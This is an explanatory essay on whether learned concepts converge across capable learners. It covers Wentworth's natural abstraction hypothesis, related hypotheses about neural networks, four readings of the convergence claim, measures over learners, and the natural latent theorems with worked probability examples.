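# Convergence claims about learned concepts: do they cover every capable learner or only typical trained networks?

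## What convergence claims say and the terms they use

Several hypotheses in machine learning hold that different systems that learn to predict the same world end up using the same concepts. These hypotheses matter most in AI alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. Suppose two systems receive video from the same camera above a park, and each has to predict the next few seconds. Wind moves the branches, and people walk behind trunks and reappear on the other side. After enough training, both systems predict equally well. An engineer inspects one and finds internal variables that track each tree's position, thickness and lean. Must the other system also contain something that corresponds to "tree"?

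The answer depends on whether the question covers every system that predicts well, only systems of a feasible size, or only the networks that ordinary training tends to produce.

### The vocabulary

A *learner* is any system that turns data into predictions or actions, such as a child learning which dogs bite, a spam filter, or a neural network. A *capable predictor* is a learner whose predictions reach a stated level of accuracy on a stated range of situations. For example, a weather service might correctly predict the next day's rain in one country nine days out of ten. The range matters as much as the accuracy. A chess program that has no concept of a tree is not a counterexample to a convergence claim, because it makes no predictions about trees. *Loss* is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts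 the network's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps that lower the loss.

A *latent* is an unobserved variable in a model that helps explain the observations. For example, a doctor who sees fever, a cough and aching limbs may explain them by influenza, which she has not seen. An *abstraction* is a summary of a system that keeps what is useful for prediction and drops the rest. A bus timetable leaves out the driver and the engine, but a passenger can still use it to plan a day. The *ontology* of a learner is the set of internal variables in which it models the world. Two learners can have different ontologies and still agree on results, just as one bookkeeper can enter a shop's accounts by customer and another by month, and both get the same total for the year without sharing any entries.

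A neural network's *representation* is its internal activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input, as distinct from its output. A concept need not correspond to a single unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They therefore look for "features", which correspond to directions in the space of activations, meaning weighted combinations of units. Someone who searches the second park system for "tree" has to search those combinations as well as single units.

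### Prediction without the concept

A learner can predict well without having a given concept. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, illustrates this in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) with two agents, Alice and Bob. They give about the same odds on anything they can both observe, but their models of what lies behind the observations may have nothing in common.

The mathematics is short. Write X for everything that agents A and B both observe, and Λ for the latent in A's model. A's prediction is a sum over the values λ that the latent can take:

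P_A(X) = Σ_λ P_A(λ) · P_A(X | λ)

B's prediction has the same form but uses B's own latent. If the agents make the same predictions, the two sums are equal, but this constrains the terms inside them very little.

Suppose two neighbours report each morning whether it rained in the night. Agent A has a hidden variable for rain. It assumes that rain falls on half of all nights and that each neighbour is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. Agent B has no such variable. It gives the first neighbour a 50% chance of reporting rain and the second an 82% chance of agreeing with the first. Both agents assign a probability of 0.41 to two reports of rain, 0.41 to two reports of a dry night, and 0.09 to each of the two ways the neighbours can disagree. Bets on the reports therefore can't distinguish the agents, even though only A has anything that corresponds to rain.

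The same toy case suggests why one might still expect convergence. With twenty neighbours, A needs only two numbers, the frequency of rain and the reliability of a witness. A system that stores a separate probability for every possible pattern of reports needs 1,048,575 numbers (2^20 − 1), and at one pattern a day, collecting that many observations would take almost 2,900 years. With the right probabilities, this system would predict exactly as well as A, so the reason to expect a learner to form a rain variable is that it saves memory and data, not that accurate prediction requires it.

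Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this gap, where two agents agree on the observations but may use completely different latents. They look for extra conditions under which one agent's latent does translate into the other's. Roughly, these conditions are that a latent makes parts of the world independent of each other and can be read from each part alone.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

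Wentworth set out the best-known convergence claim in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has three parts. The first, *abstractability*, is that our "physical world abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans". The third, *convergence*, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same" concepts.

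Dimensions here are the separate quantities that a description needs. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one quantity, the gear's angle of rotation. "Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or separated by enough noise.

Abstractability is a claim about physics and could be true even if no one existed. Human-compatibility links the physics to everyday vocabulary, and it can hold to different degrees. The 2021 post uses the word "exactly", while a set of slides by Wentworth uses "most human concepts". Convergence is a claim about learners, and it could hold even if human-compatibility failed, if machines all settled on one set of summaries and people used another.

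Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, which could be tested by simulating a physical system in detail, measuring how much of its state matters at a distance, and checking whether people recognise the result. He considers convergence a more mathematical question, one for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, guided by experiments on trained predictors. In 2021 he was not sure what those theorems should state. A year later, in AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan asked him what class of agents he had in mind, and he answered that the mathematics did not explicitly cover that question yet. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of his programme, distinguishes the hypothesis from a further claim about the right mathematical description of natural abstractions. The hypothesis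 could still hold even if that description were wrong.

The standard example is a gas in a closed box, modeled as balls that bounce off each other and the walls without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. Everything else is subject to chaos, which here means that a small error about a ball's position grows with each collision. If the error grew tenfold each time (an illustrative figure), a measurement good to twelve decimal places would be useless after a dozen collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air goes through billions of them every second. Very soon, the energy, the number of balls and the volume are practically all that anyone could use to predict the gas. Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* adds that this holds whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien.

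This argument is convincing for gases, but as Wentworth stresses, it is mostly about the physical system and hardly about minds. The physics determines what information is available to a predictor, but not how the predictor stores it. Three learners could all predict the pressure gauge's reading correctly and still store that information differently. One might store the energy. Another might store the temperature, which is equivalent once the particle count is known. A third might spread the energy over a hundred scrambled numbers, from which an outsider could recover it only with great effort.

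Gas is also the easiest case for the hypothesis, because physics identifies quantities that never change. A tree lacks such clearly fixed quantities because it grows, sheds leaves and loses limbs. A timber merchant and an ornithologist also need rather different summaries of the same oak. Those summaries may overlap a good deal, so the difference doesn't refute the hypothesis, but extending it from gases to trees requires a separate argument.

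Wentworth gave a separate argument about minds in the AXRP interview. There are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort images of a million bits into apples and non-apples. A learner that had to eliminate the wrong ones by brute force would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled images, but a small child needs only one or two. So children must already have some notion of which things a word might refer to, and natural abstractions would explain what that notion is. The arithmetic rules out brute force, but it cannot show whether the narrowing comes from the world, which every learner shares, or from the human brain, which an artificial learner need not resemble.

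### Two related hypotheses about neural networks

Before Wentworth's post, Olah and colleagues had proposed what people now call the *universality hypothesis*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim deliberately speculative. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, so the claim covers how features are connected as well as the features themselves. Their clearest case was a family of units that detect curves, which they found in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully.

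Huh, Cheung and colleagues put forward the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes, some on images and some on text, are approaching one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. By their account, the networks come to share a pattern of similarity, meaning which inputs a network places close together and which far apart. An earlier version applied only to vision. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a 2021 paper on computer vision named it the "Anna Karenina scenario", after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, reflecting the idea that successful models may all be alike.

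Both hypotheses concern neural networks that people have trained, and their evidence comes from such networks. Wentworth's phrase about cognitive architectures covers a much wider range of systems.

### Three kinds of failure

"The concepts do not converge" can describe three different situations, and arguments about convergence often slide from one to another.

*Learners may differ from one another.* Two systems that predict motorway traffic might have different ontologies. One might track individual cars, and the other the density and speed of traffic on each stretch of road. Both sets of variables are compact, and traffic engineers use both.

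*Learners may differ from humans.* *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples. A slight change to the pixels, which a person barely notices, makes the classifier confidently output "toaster". The essay interprets this as evidence that the classifier learned a somewhat different concept, which matches the human concept on natural images but quickly diverges from it on others. Even if every classifier learned that same concept, it would still differ from the human one.

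It is harder to judge how deep such a mismatch goes. The essay also describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. The alterations that still fooled those classifiers made sense to human viewers. One turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow. So at least part of the mismatch came from the design of the classifier. Sometimes a network merely has a concept that people had not thought of. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, apparently as a cue to the edge of an object. The units puzzled them at first but seemed simple in retrospect.

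*Learners may have no compact abstractions at all.* Wentworth raised this possibility himself in his AXRP interview. A system can encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt everything on the way out, with what looks like noise in between, and still behave optimally. The middle of such a system contains no summary of any kind, so there is no unfamiliar concept to decipher. He concluded that optimal behaviour alone cannot explain the structure he expects to find in learners. He looked for an explanation in how selection works, since evolution and training may favour solutions that keep working when the data or parameters change slightly.

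Evidence about one of these failures can have almost no bearing on the others. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a 2026 conference paper by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, compares 630 AI models with brain scans of four people who looked at natural images. Such a comparison bears on the difference between machines and humans. If a model scored badly, though, the comparison would not show whether it had compact abstractions that people lack or no compact abstractions at all.

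### What depends on the scope

Two kinds of alignment plan rely on a machine containing human concepts. One aims to interpret the machine and the other to direct it. On interpretation, Wentworth argues in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* that reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit is the easy part, and that most of the value for alignment lies in matching something inside the network to something outside it that people also represent. On directing the machine, *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if a system's model of the world represents human values accurately enough, engineers could build a fairly simple optimiser around it that targets that representation. The same page says this is far from a sufficient plan for safety.

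A plan to read a concept inside a machine, or to point at it, needs the concept to be in the particular system that someone builds. A convergence claim about networks from ordinary training might cover today's language models but not a system made by some other method. The way convergence fails also matters. If a machine has compact variables that differ from human ones, a translation may still make the plan work, provided that someone can find it and has enough computing power to compute it. If a system has only noise between its inputs and outputs, an engineer would have nothing to read or point at.

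A partial match may be the most awkward outcome, because it is hard to notice. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the apple case to moral concepts. An AI's notion of goodness could match the human notion in a very large number of cases, but stop matching it once a strong optimiser exploits the remaining difference. The essay leaves open whether present systems are like that.

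## Four readings of "a wide variety of learners"

Wentworth claims that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will come to use the same concepts. This wording leaves open whether a single exception would prove him wrong. The phrase has at least four readings, and an observation that refutes the claim on one reading can be irrelevant on another.

To distinguish the readings, let C be the set of all capable predictors, at one fixed accuracy and range of situations, and let A ≈ B mean that the abstractions of learners A and B translate into each other. This leaves open how exact the translation must be and how much computation it may take. Anyone comparing the readings has to hold both fixed.

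On the *every-learner reading*, the claim covers all capable predictors, however they came about:

for all A and B in C: A ≈ B

A single counterexample refutes this claim, and it can be a description on paper if the system described really would predict well. Only a proof could support the claim. If a laboratory compared a million networks and found perfect agreement, it would still have examined only a million members of an infinite set, all made in much the same way.

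The *bounded-learner reading* adds a budget b, which caps memory, computation and data:

for all A and B in C with cost(A) ≤ b and cost(B) ≤ b: A ≈ B

A counterexample now counts only if it fits the budget. A predictor that needs more memory than the Earth has atoms doesn't refute a claim about learners the size of a data centre. If a counterexample does fit, a defender can restrict the claim to a smaller b, but below some budget no learner predicts well enough, and the claim is then true only because it covers no learners. Support again has to come from a proof, this time that predicting well enough without the shared abstractions takes more resources than b allows. Experiments can refute the claim, but they can establish it only if b is small enough for someone to check every program.

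The *typical-learner reading* names a training procedure T, meaning an architecture, a data set, an optimiser and a rule for choosing the random starting weights. If A and B come from two independent runs of T, then

Pr(A ≈ B, given that both are in C) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure rate that the claim tolerates. A system that someone wrote by hand has no bearing on this, because T did not produce it. A strange network that did come out of T counts as one failure among many runs. Here experiments can lend real support. If 300 independent pairs all match, the failure rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would give 300 matches in a row only about one time in twenty. But the result covers T alone.

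Finally, on the *some-pairs reading*, C need only contain two different learners A and B with A ≈ B. One matching pair, such as a network and a copy of it with two units swapped, is enough to prove this, and finding a mismatched pair doesn't refute it. Nobody defends this as a hypothesis, but a paper that reports a striking similarity between two models supports only this reading unless it explains how the researchers picked them.

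None of the four formulas has a term for humans. Human-compatibility needs a separate condition, A ≈ H, where H is a human, which T does not produce. All 600 networks in the 300 pairs could match each other while none of them matches H.

The 2023 review *Natural Abstractions* splits the hypothesis into narrower claims. One is that most cognitive systems learn *subsets* of the same abstractions, which two systems could satisfy even if their subsets don't overlap. Another is that most *general* cognitive systems *can* learn the same abstractions. For example, a person who has never seen snow lacks the concept but would learn it from a few examples. This second claim is somewhat reassuring about future machines, but an engineer can't find a concept in a system that hasn't learned it yet. Both claims cover only "most" systems, so they allow exceptions. *Natural Abstractions* also notes that no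 theorem had yet shown that selection leads to any form of convergence.

### What "most" counts

With infinitely many learners, "most" has no meaning without a measure, a rule that gives each set of learners a share of the total. For example, half of all whole numbers are even if they are listed in the usual order, but only a third are even if two odd numbers follow each even one, though both lists include every number. Programs have the same problem, because anyone can make endless versions of a program by adding instructions that do nothing.

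Arguments about learners use three measures: the number of programs, the volume of parameter space (the chance that randomly chosen weights give a certain kind of network), and the distribution of outcomes from actual training runs.

An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a toy machine predicts high tide at one harbour and has eight on/off switches for weights, giving 256 settings. Exactly five programs on this machine predict well enough. One has a variable for the position of the moon and runs whenever switches 1, 2 and 3 are on, so 2^5 = 32 settings produce it. The other four store tables of past tides, each in a different form. Each of these needs seven switches in exact positions, so only two settings produce it. Only one of the five good programs has a moon variable, but 32 of the 40 settings that predict well produce that program.

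One in five programs (20%) uses the moon variable, but by volume the share is 80%, because 32 of the 40 good settings use it. Training starts with every switch off, flips one switch at a time, and keeps a flip only if it improves the predictions. Each table entry improves them a little right away, but the moon variable has no effect until all three of its switches are on. Every training run therefore ends in a table, and the share that uses the moon variable is 0%. A training rule that could flip three switches together might find the moon variable in one step.

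Weighting programs by length, with the weight halved for every extra switch a program has to fix, also gives 80%. The result is the same because a program that fixes fewer switches leaves more of them free and so fills more of the space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes earlier evidence of a similar pattern in real networks, where the probability that random weights produce a function falls roughly exponentially as the function gets more complex.

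The tide machine also shows where counting arguments are weak. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A training rule can be such a reason. In the example, it leads to a Y even though Xs make up 80% of the space by volume.

Researchers can't list every program that a real network might run, but they can compare volume with training. They sample by volume with a procedure called Guess & Check, which draws weights at random until a network fits the training data. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient step from a random batch of the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how likely SGD is to arrive at a given function with how likely random weights are to produce that function if they fit the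 same data. The two probabilities correlated "remarkably well", although the figures for random weights came from a mathematical approximation.

Later results are more mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. They proved that as the network gets wider, Guess & Check ends up no better on new data than random weights that ignore the training data, and, under somewhat different assumptions, that it becomes perfect as the network gets deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes for image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Even the smallest has 75,958 weights, far too many to check every setting, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics that moves randomly through the settings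 and avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often. Using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, they found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew.

So volume can be used as a proxy for training outcomes in some conditions but not in others. Even then, the comparisons cover only which functions the networks compute or how well they do on new data. Networks that make the same predictions can have different internal variables, so matching test scores don't show that the networks learned the same concepts.

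*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes a measure over learning algorithms instead of networks. Under this measure, a concept is more natural if algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently have a stronger built-in bias towards it. The essay makes each algorithm's weight "inversely proportional" to its efficiency, which taken literally would make the least efficient learners count most. The author presumably meant the reverse. Even then, the measure would need a definition of efficiency, and the ranking of algorithms could change depending on whether it means using little data, little time or little memory.

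### The class Wentworth has in mind

In the tide example, the training rule doesn't search for the moon once it has found a table that works. Charlie Steiner, a critic of the natural abstractions programme, calls this kind of search lazy in *Take 5*. Once a neural network has one way to solve a problem, training doesn't push it towards a second, because a second wouldn't raise its score. The abstractions it learns may therefore depend heavily on its starting weights. Steiner expects both people and networks to miss a sizeable fraction of the abstractions that most agents would find useful.

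Steiner distinguishes two meanings of "natural". An abstraction might be useful to a wide variety of agents, or it might be vital, so that an agent can't do certain tasks without it. Vital abstractions would be easy to detect, because a network that lacked one would have a high loss. But Steiner suspects that the vital ones are things like "discrete object" and that "human values" is not among them.

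Wentworth answered in a comment under the post that he usually means something in between. Natural abstractions should be convergent for "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", in the words *Natural Abstractions* attributes to him. This standard is stricter than usefulness but weaker than necessity, since local search can't reach every useful structure. Local selection presumably means a process that changes a system in small steps and keeps what works, as evolution and gradient descent do. Brains and trained networks would then count, but a program that someone found by trying every possible program in order would not.

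This restricts how a learner came about, so it is closest to the typical-learner reading. But Wentworth names no particular procedure or failure rate, so nobody can yet draw a sample and test it.

### The triviality objection

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that such restrictions can empty the hypothesis of content. Suppose two systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and one through a black-and-white camera, and only the first acquires a concept of blue. A defender will reply that the cameras differ, so the hypothesis must require similar senses. An islander who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one, so it must also require similar environments. A tarantula would not grasp "Bulgaria" however much it was taught about the country, so the systems must also be similar in size and processing power. The essay makes the same point with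 a small pixel game, in which a program of unlimited length needs no abstraction. Honeybees have a concept of the dance that signals nectar 40 metres away, but most people never learn it because they have no use for it, so the systems must have similar goals as well.

With all four conditions, "a wide variety" covers rather few learners. The essay calls the end point of adding such conditions the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems share abstractions if they are exactly the same in every respect. Its author offers to design a system that lacks any given abstraction by changing one of the four conditions.

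Wentworth replied point by point and accepted only the condition on environments outright. He argued that learners with different senses just need more capability to converge. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and still learned to speak. That example is weaker than it looks because Keller had a sense of touch, while the essay imagined someone who could only smell.

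He rejected the conditions on constraints and goals. If systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge, that would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But he required that the goals and constraints reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and that the system actually achieve them. This excludes the tarantula and the honeybee, since neither is general enough. Weaker systems would use some subset of the natural abstractions, and similar senses or goals would make those subsets more alike.

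The proviso could make the argument circular. Wentworth says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If that is the definition of "general", then general systems share abstractions by definition, and no observation could count against the claim. To avoid this, researchers have to measure a system's capability by its scores on tasks or predictions, and only then examine its concepts.

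The essay's author then asked whether it is impossible to model the world without natural abstractions. Wentworth said it is possible but far less efficient. A system could simulate everything at the quantum level with exponentially large amounts of computation, or it might need exponentially many rounds of training. He thinks reasoning that is both efficient and correct relies on natural abstractions, so he expects "basically-all highly capable systems" to use them in practice.

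This rules out the every-learner reading, because the quantum simulator predicts very well, and so belongs to C, but doesn't have to use the abstractions. The remaining claim is either about bounded learners, with no stated b, or about typical learners, with no stated T.

The word "exponentially" does help Wentworth, though. Suppose the resources needed to do without abstractions double with every part added to the system. A learner with a thousand times the resources could then handle systems with only about ten more parts, since 2^10 = 1,024, and the exact value of b would hardly matter. To use this defence, Wentworth would have to show that *every* way of avoiding natural abstractions needs this much, not just brute-force simulation, which is the most obvious way.

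Discreteness is the part of the hypothesis that can still fail in narrow or weak systems. Wentworth holds that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions from which all learners choose. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the alternative with a gear. A learner could track the gear's rotation speed and temperature separately, or only a mixture of them, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. Varying the two multipliers smoothly gives a continuous range of concepts. If abstractions are discrete, learners should rarely use such mixtures, and researchers could look for them in trained networks. No theorem supported this prediction at the time of the review, because the mathematics defined all the shared information at once and did not divide it into separate concepts.

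### When a restriction is principled

Most general claims hold only under conditions, so a list of conditions isn't a fault in itself. It is a problem when people add a condition only because someone found a counterexample.

With a principled restriction, an outsider can tell whether a learner belongs to the class without knowing whether its concepts match other learners'. "Uses at most a petabyte of memory" is one example. The restriction should also explain why the members converge. A cap on memory does, because it favours learners that compress what they know. "Has the same kind of camera" also explains convergence, but it places the cause in the learners rather than in the world. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that agreement among similar systems doesn't show whether their shared concepts reflect the world or only the pressures those systems have in common.

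A commenter on that essay would allow only shared pressures that are close to universal, namely to predict well and to use time and space efficiently. If convergence needs more than these, the commenter writes, the claim is no longer strong in the way that matters. The essay counts efficiency among these pressures because all physical computation uses resources. Every real learner therefore has *some* budget, but this doesn't justify any particular value of b, and a defender who lowers b after each counterexample is doing what the triviality objection describes. A defender can avoid this by fixing b in advance, for instance at the resources of the largest training run to date, and accepting that one capable system below it with untranslatable concepts would refute the claim.

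Goals are harder to limit in this way because they have no obvious unit. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion from Alex Altair, another participant in the discussions behind the essay. Small changes to a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and large changes in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. If someone could define the distance between goals and the distance between abstractions, a defender could no longer stretch the condition "similar goals" at will. The essay reports finding no work that does this.

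A restriction to a single training procedure can also be principled, depending on what the claim is for. An engineer who wants to find a concept in next year's model needs to know about the systems her procedure produces, and doesn't need to know whether an alien would share the concept. But she can't use the same evidence to argue that the concept is a feature of the world. And if her laboratory changes the optimiser, she has to sample again, because her 300 matching pairs are evidence only about the old T.

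## What the natural latent theorems assume about the agents they cover

The engineer could skip this sampling if a proof covered whatever her new optimiser might produce. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) comes closest to such a proof. It gives conditions under which an agent can be certain that its latent is a function of another agent's latent, however the other agent works. This result covers a very wide range of agents, even ones that just store the raw data, but it guarantees less about them than the natural abstraction hypothesis claims.

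### The set-up

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that they hold probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability theory. Each has a model of the same environment, with two observables, X1 and X2, and a latent, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. They give the same probabilities to everything that they might observe in X1 and X2:

P_A(X1, X2) = P_B(X1, X2) for all values

They also agree on how to divide the observations into X1 and X2. Finally, each agent's latent has to account for everything that connects the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*:

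P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

The neighbours who report overnight rain fit this set-up. Let X1 be the reports of ten neighbours north of the road and X2 the reports of ten neighbours south of it. In agent A's model, rain mediates between X1 and X2. The northern reports help A predict the southern ones only because they reveal whether it rained, so they add nothing once A knows that.

The other condition is *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if either observable is enough to work it out:

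Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has an example. Alice draws green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two finished drawings. They appear in both, and for someone who already knows them, seeing Alice's purple lines doesn't help predict Bob's.

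Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorems allow for errors, measured in bits. The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits needed to record its value, which is 1 for a fair coin. The redundancy error for X1 is H(Λ | X1), the entropy of Λ that remains once X1 is known. The mediation error is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information that X1 and X2 still share once Λ is known.

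Rain has no mediation error in A's model, because A assumes that the neighbours err independently. The redundancy error depends on how the reports are grouped. If X1 and X2 are single reports, each right 90% of the time, then either one alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about rain, nearly half of the original amount, so rain is a poor natural latent of the two. With ten reports on each side, the figure drops to 0.0027 bits, and rain becomes an excellent natural latent. Another reason Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping is that their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows. They would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500.

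### Why a mediator must contain the redundant information

Wentworth and Lorell call their main theorem "Mediator Determines Redund", where a *redund* is any variable that satisfies redundancy. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is a redund over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But redundancy makes f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal to Λ′. If Λ′ could still vary, observing f1(X1) would give information about f2(X2), which contradicts their independence. Λ′ therefore has a single value for each value of Λ.

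With errors, the result becomes:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

If both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, the right-hand side is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, which is the form in the paper. For the two groups of neighbours, this bound is 0.0054 bits. *Any* variable that mediates exactly between the northern and southern reports therefore almost determines whether it rained, even if the agent using it has never heard of rain.

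The second theorem, Guaranteed Translatability, applies this to Alice and Bob. It assumes that they agree on the observables and that both their latents mediate. Then

Λ_A is a function of Λ_B for *every* Λ_B that Bob might use

if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent. The "if" half follows directly from Mediator Determines Redund. Alice's natural latent is a redund and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's determines hers.

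For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell consider a hard case, in which Bob uses X1 itself as his latent. The assumptions allow this. X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X2. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 too. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

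### What the guarantee covers

Like the every-learner reading, the theorem makes a claim about every agent in a class. It sets no limit on Bob's memory or computing time, and it applies whether gradient descent, evolution or a programmer produced him. The class consists of agents that agree with Alice about X1 and X2 and whose latents mediate between those two variables, which is different from the class of all capable predictors.

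A memoriser belongs to this class. If Bob stores all ten northern reports and has no notion of weather, his latent is X1, and Alice can still translate by counting the reports and taking the majority. The translation works because the reports Bob kept contain the information about rain. *Natural Abstractions* describes the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems "learn to use" the same summaries, but Bob has neither learned nor used this one.

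Translation also works in only one direction unless both Alice's and Bob's latents are natural. The stored reports are enough to work out whether it rained, but knowing whether it rained doesn't reveal which neighbour was wrong. When both latents are natural, the theorem applies twice, and each latent is a function of the other.

So the guarantee constrains systems that compress more than it constrains memorisers. A system can discard much of X1 and still predict X2 perfectly, but only if it keeps the natural latent. This holds for every method of compression.

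Including memorisers also affects which concepts qualify. The "only if" half relies on Bob being free to copy X1 or X2. In a smaller class without such copies, Alice might be able to guarantee translation for latents that fail redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents are the only translatable ones "absent further constraints", so a theorem about bounded learners could cover more of Alice's concepts, though it would need a different proof.

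### Two batches of coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches have the same median except in roughly 2% of cases, when the coin is close to fair.

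The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. The theorem's general formula then limits the uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero, a more careful count halves this bound to 0.058 bits.

An agent could store raw flips instead of the bias. If it keeps the first 1,000 flips, it has a mediator that determines the median exactly. If it keeps only the second batch, it can determine the first median to within 0.058 bits. In either case, the agent needs no concept of bias, and an outsider can compute a one-bit summary from the 1,000 bits it stores.

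The median is not a natural latent here because it fails mediation badly. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, since 800 heads in one suggests about 800 in the other, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits. The discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) includes a similar coin example that treats the first bit of the bias as a natural latent because either batch reveals it, but this checks only redundancy. Rounding the bias more finely would explain more of what the batches share, but the batches would more often give different rounded values, so mediation would improve while redundancy got worse.

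### When no natural latent exists

For some pairs of observables, no latent both explains their connection well and has a low redundancy error. Two fair bits that agree with probability 0.75 are an example. All four combinations occur, so the only quantity that each bit determines on its own is a constant. A constant has no redundancy error, but it explains none of the 0.189 bits of information that the two share. A copy of the first bit explains all of it, but the second bit leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the copy, which is the redundancy error.

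If Alice uses the first bit as her latent and Bob uses the second, they make identical predictions, and both latents mediate. But the best guess of Alice's latent from Bob's is wrong a quarter of the time. Alice could use the constant as her latent instead, which is easy to translate because it carries no information.

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable and the observables are independent once its value is known. They expect this to hold approximately for well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, because each chunk reveals the temperature and the chunks have little else in common. They also expect it where some things change much faster than others. For example, a cat that wanders about a house all night could be in any room by dawn but is still in the same house, so the house is a natural latent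 between the cat's positions at dusk and at dawn.

The theorems do not establish how common such cases are. Someone still has to show that trees, or human values, are close enough to being natural latents for the error bounds to be informative. This would have to follow from Wentworth's abstractability claim, which is about the world rather than about agents.

### Latents that can't be read exactly

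An older definition, that of a *stochastic* natural latent, admits more latents because its redundancy condition is weaker. It requires only that each observable add little information about the latent once the other is known, so I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up, and skin that gets goosebumps, depending on the temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and vice versa, but neither reveals the exact temperature. The stricter definition, with H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε, gives a *deterministic* natural latent.

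In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's. In the later forum version of *Natural Latents*, they wrote that their earlier work with stochastic latents had needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. The deterministic definition removed the caveat but excluded latents like the temperature in the bathroom.

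They hoped to show that the exclusion matters little, because a good deterministic latent exists wherever a good stochastic one does. They announced a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it, and nobody could repair it. A year later, Lorell (2026) published a new proof in *Redux*, developed with language models and written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. It proves that for any two finite observables, some deterministic latent has a total error, summed over mediation and redundancy, of at most C times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell's value for C was 1,771. Commenters lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and one reported that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

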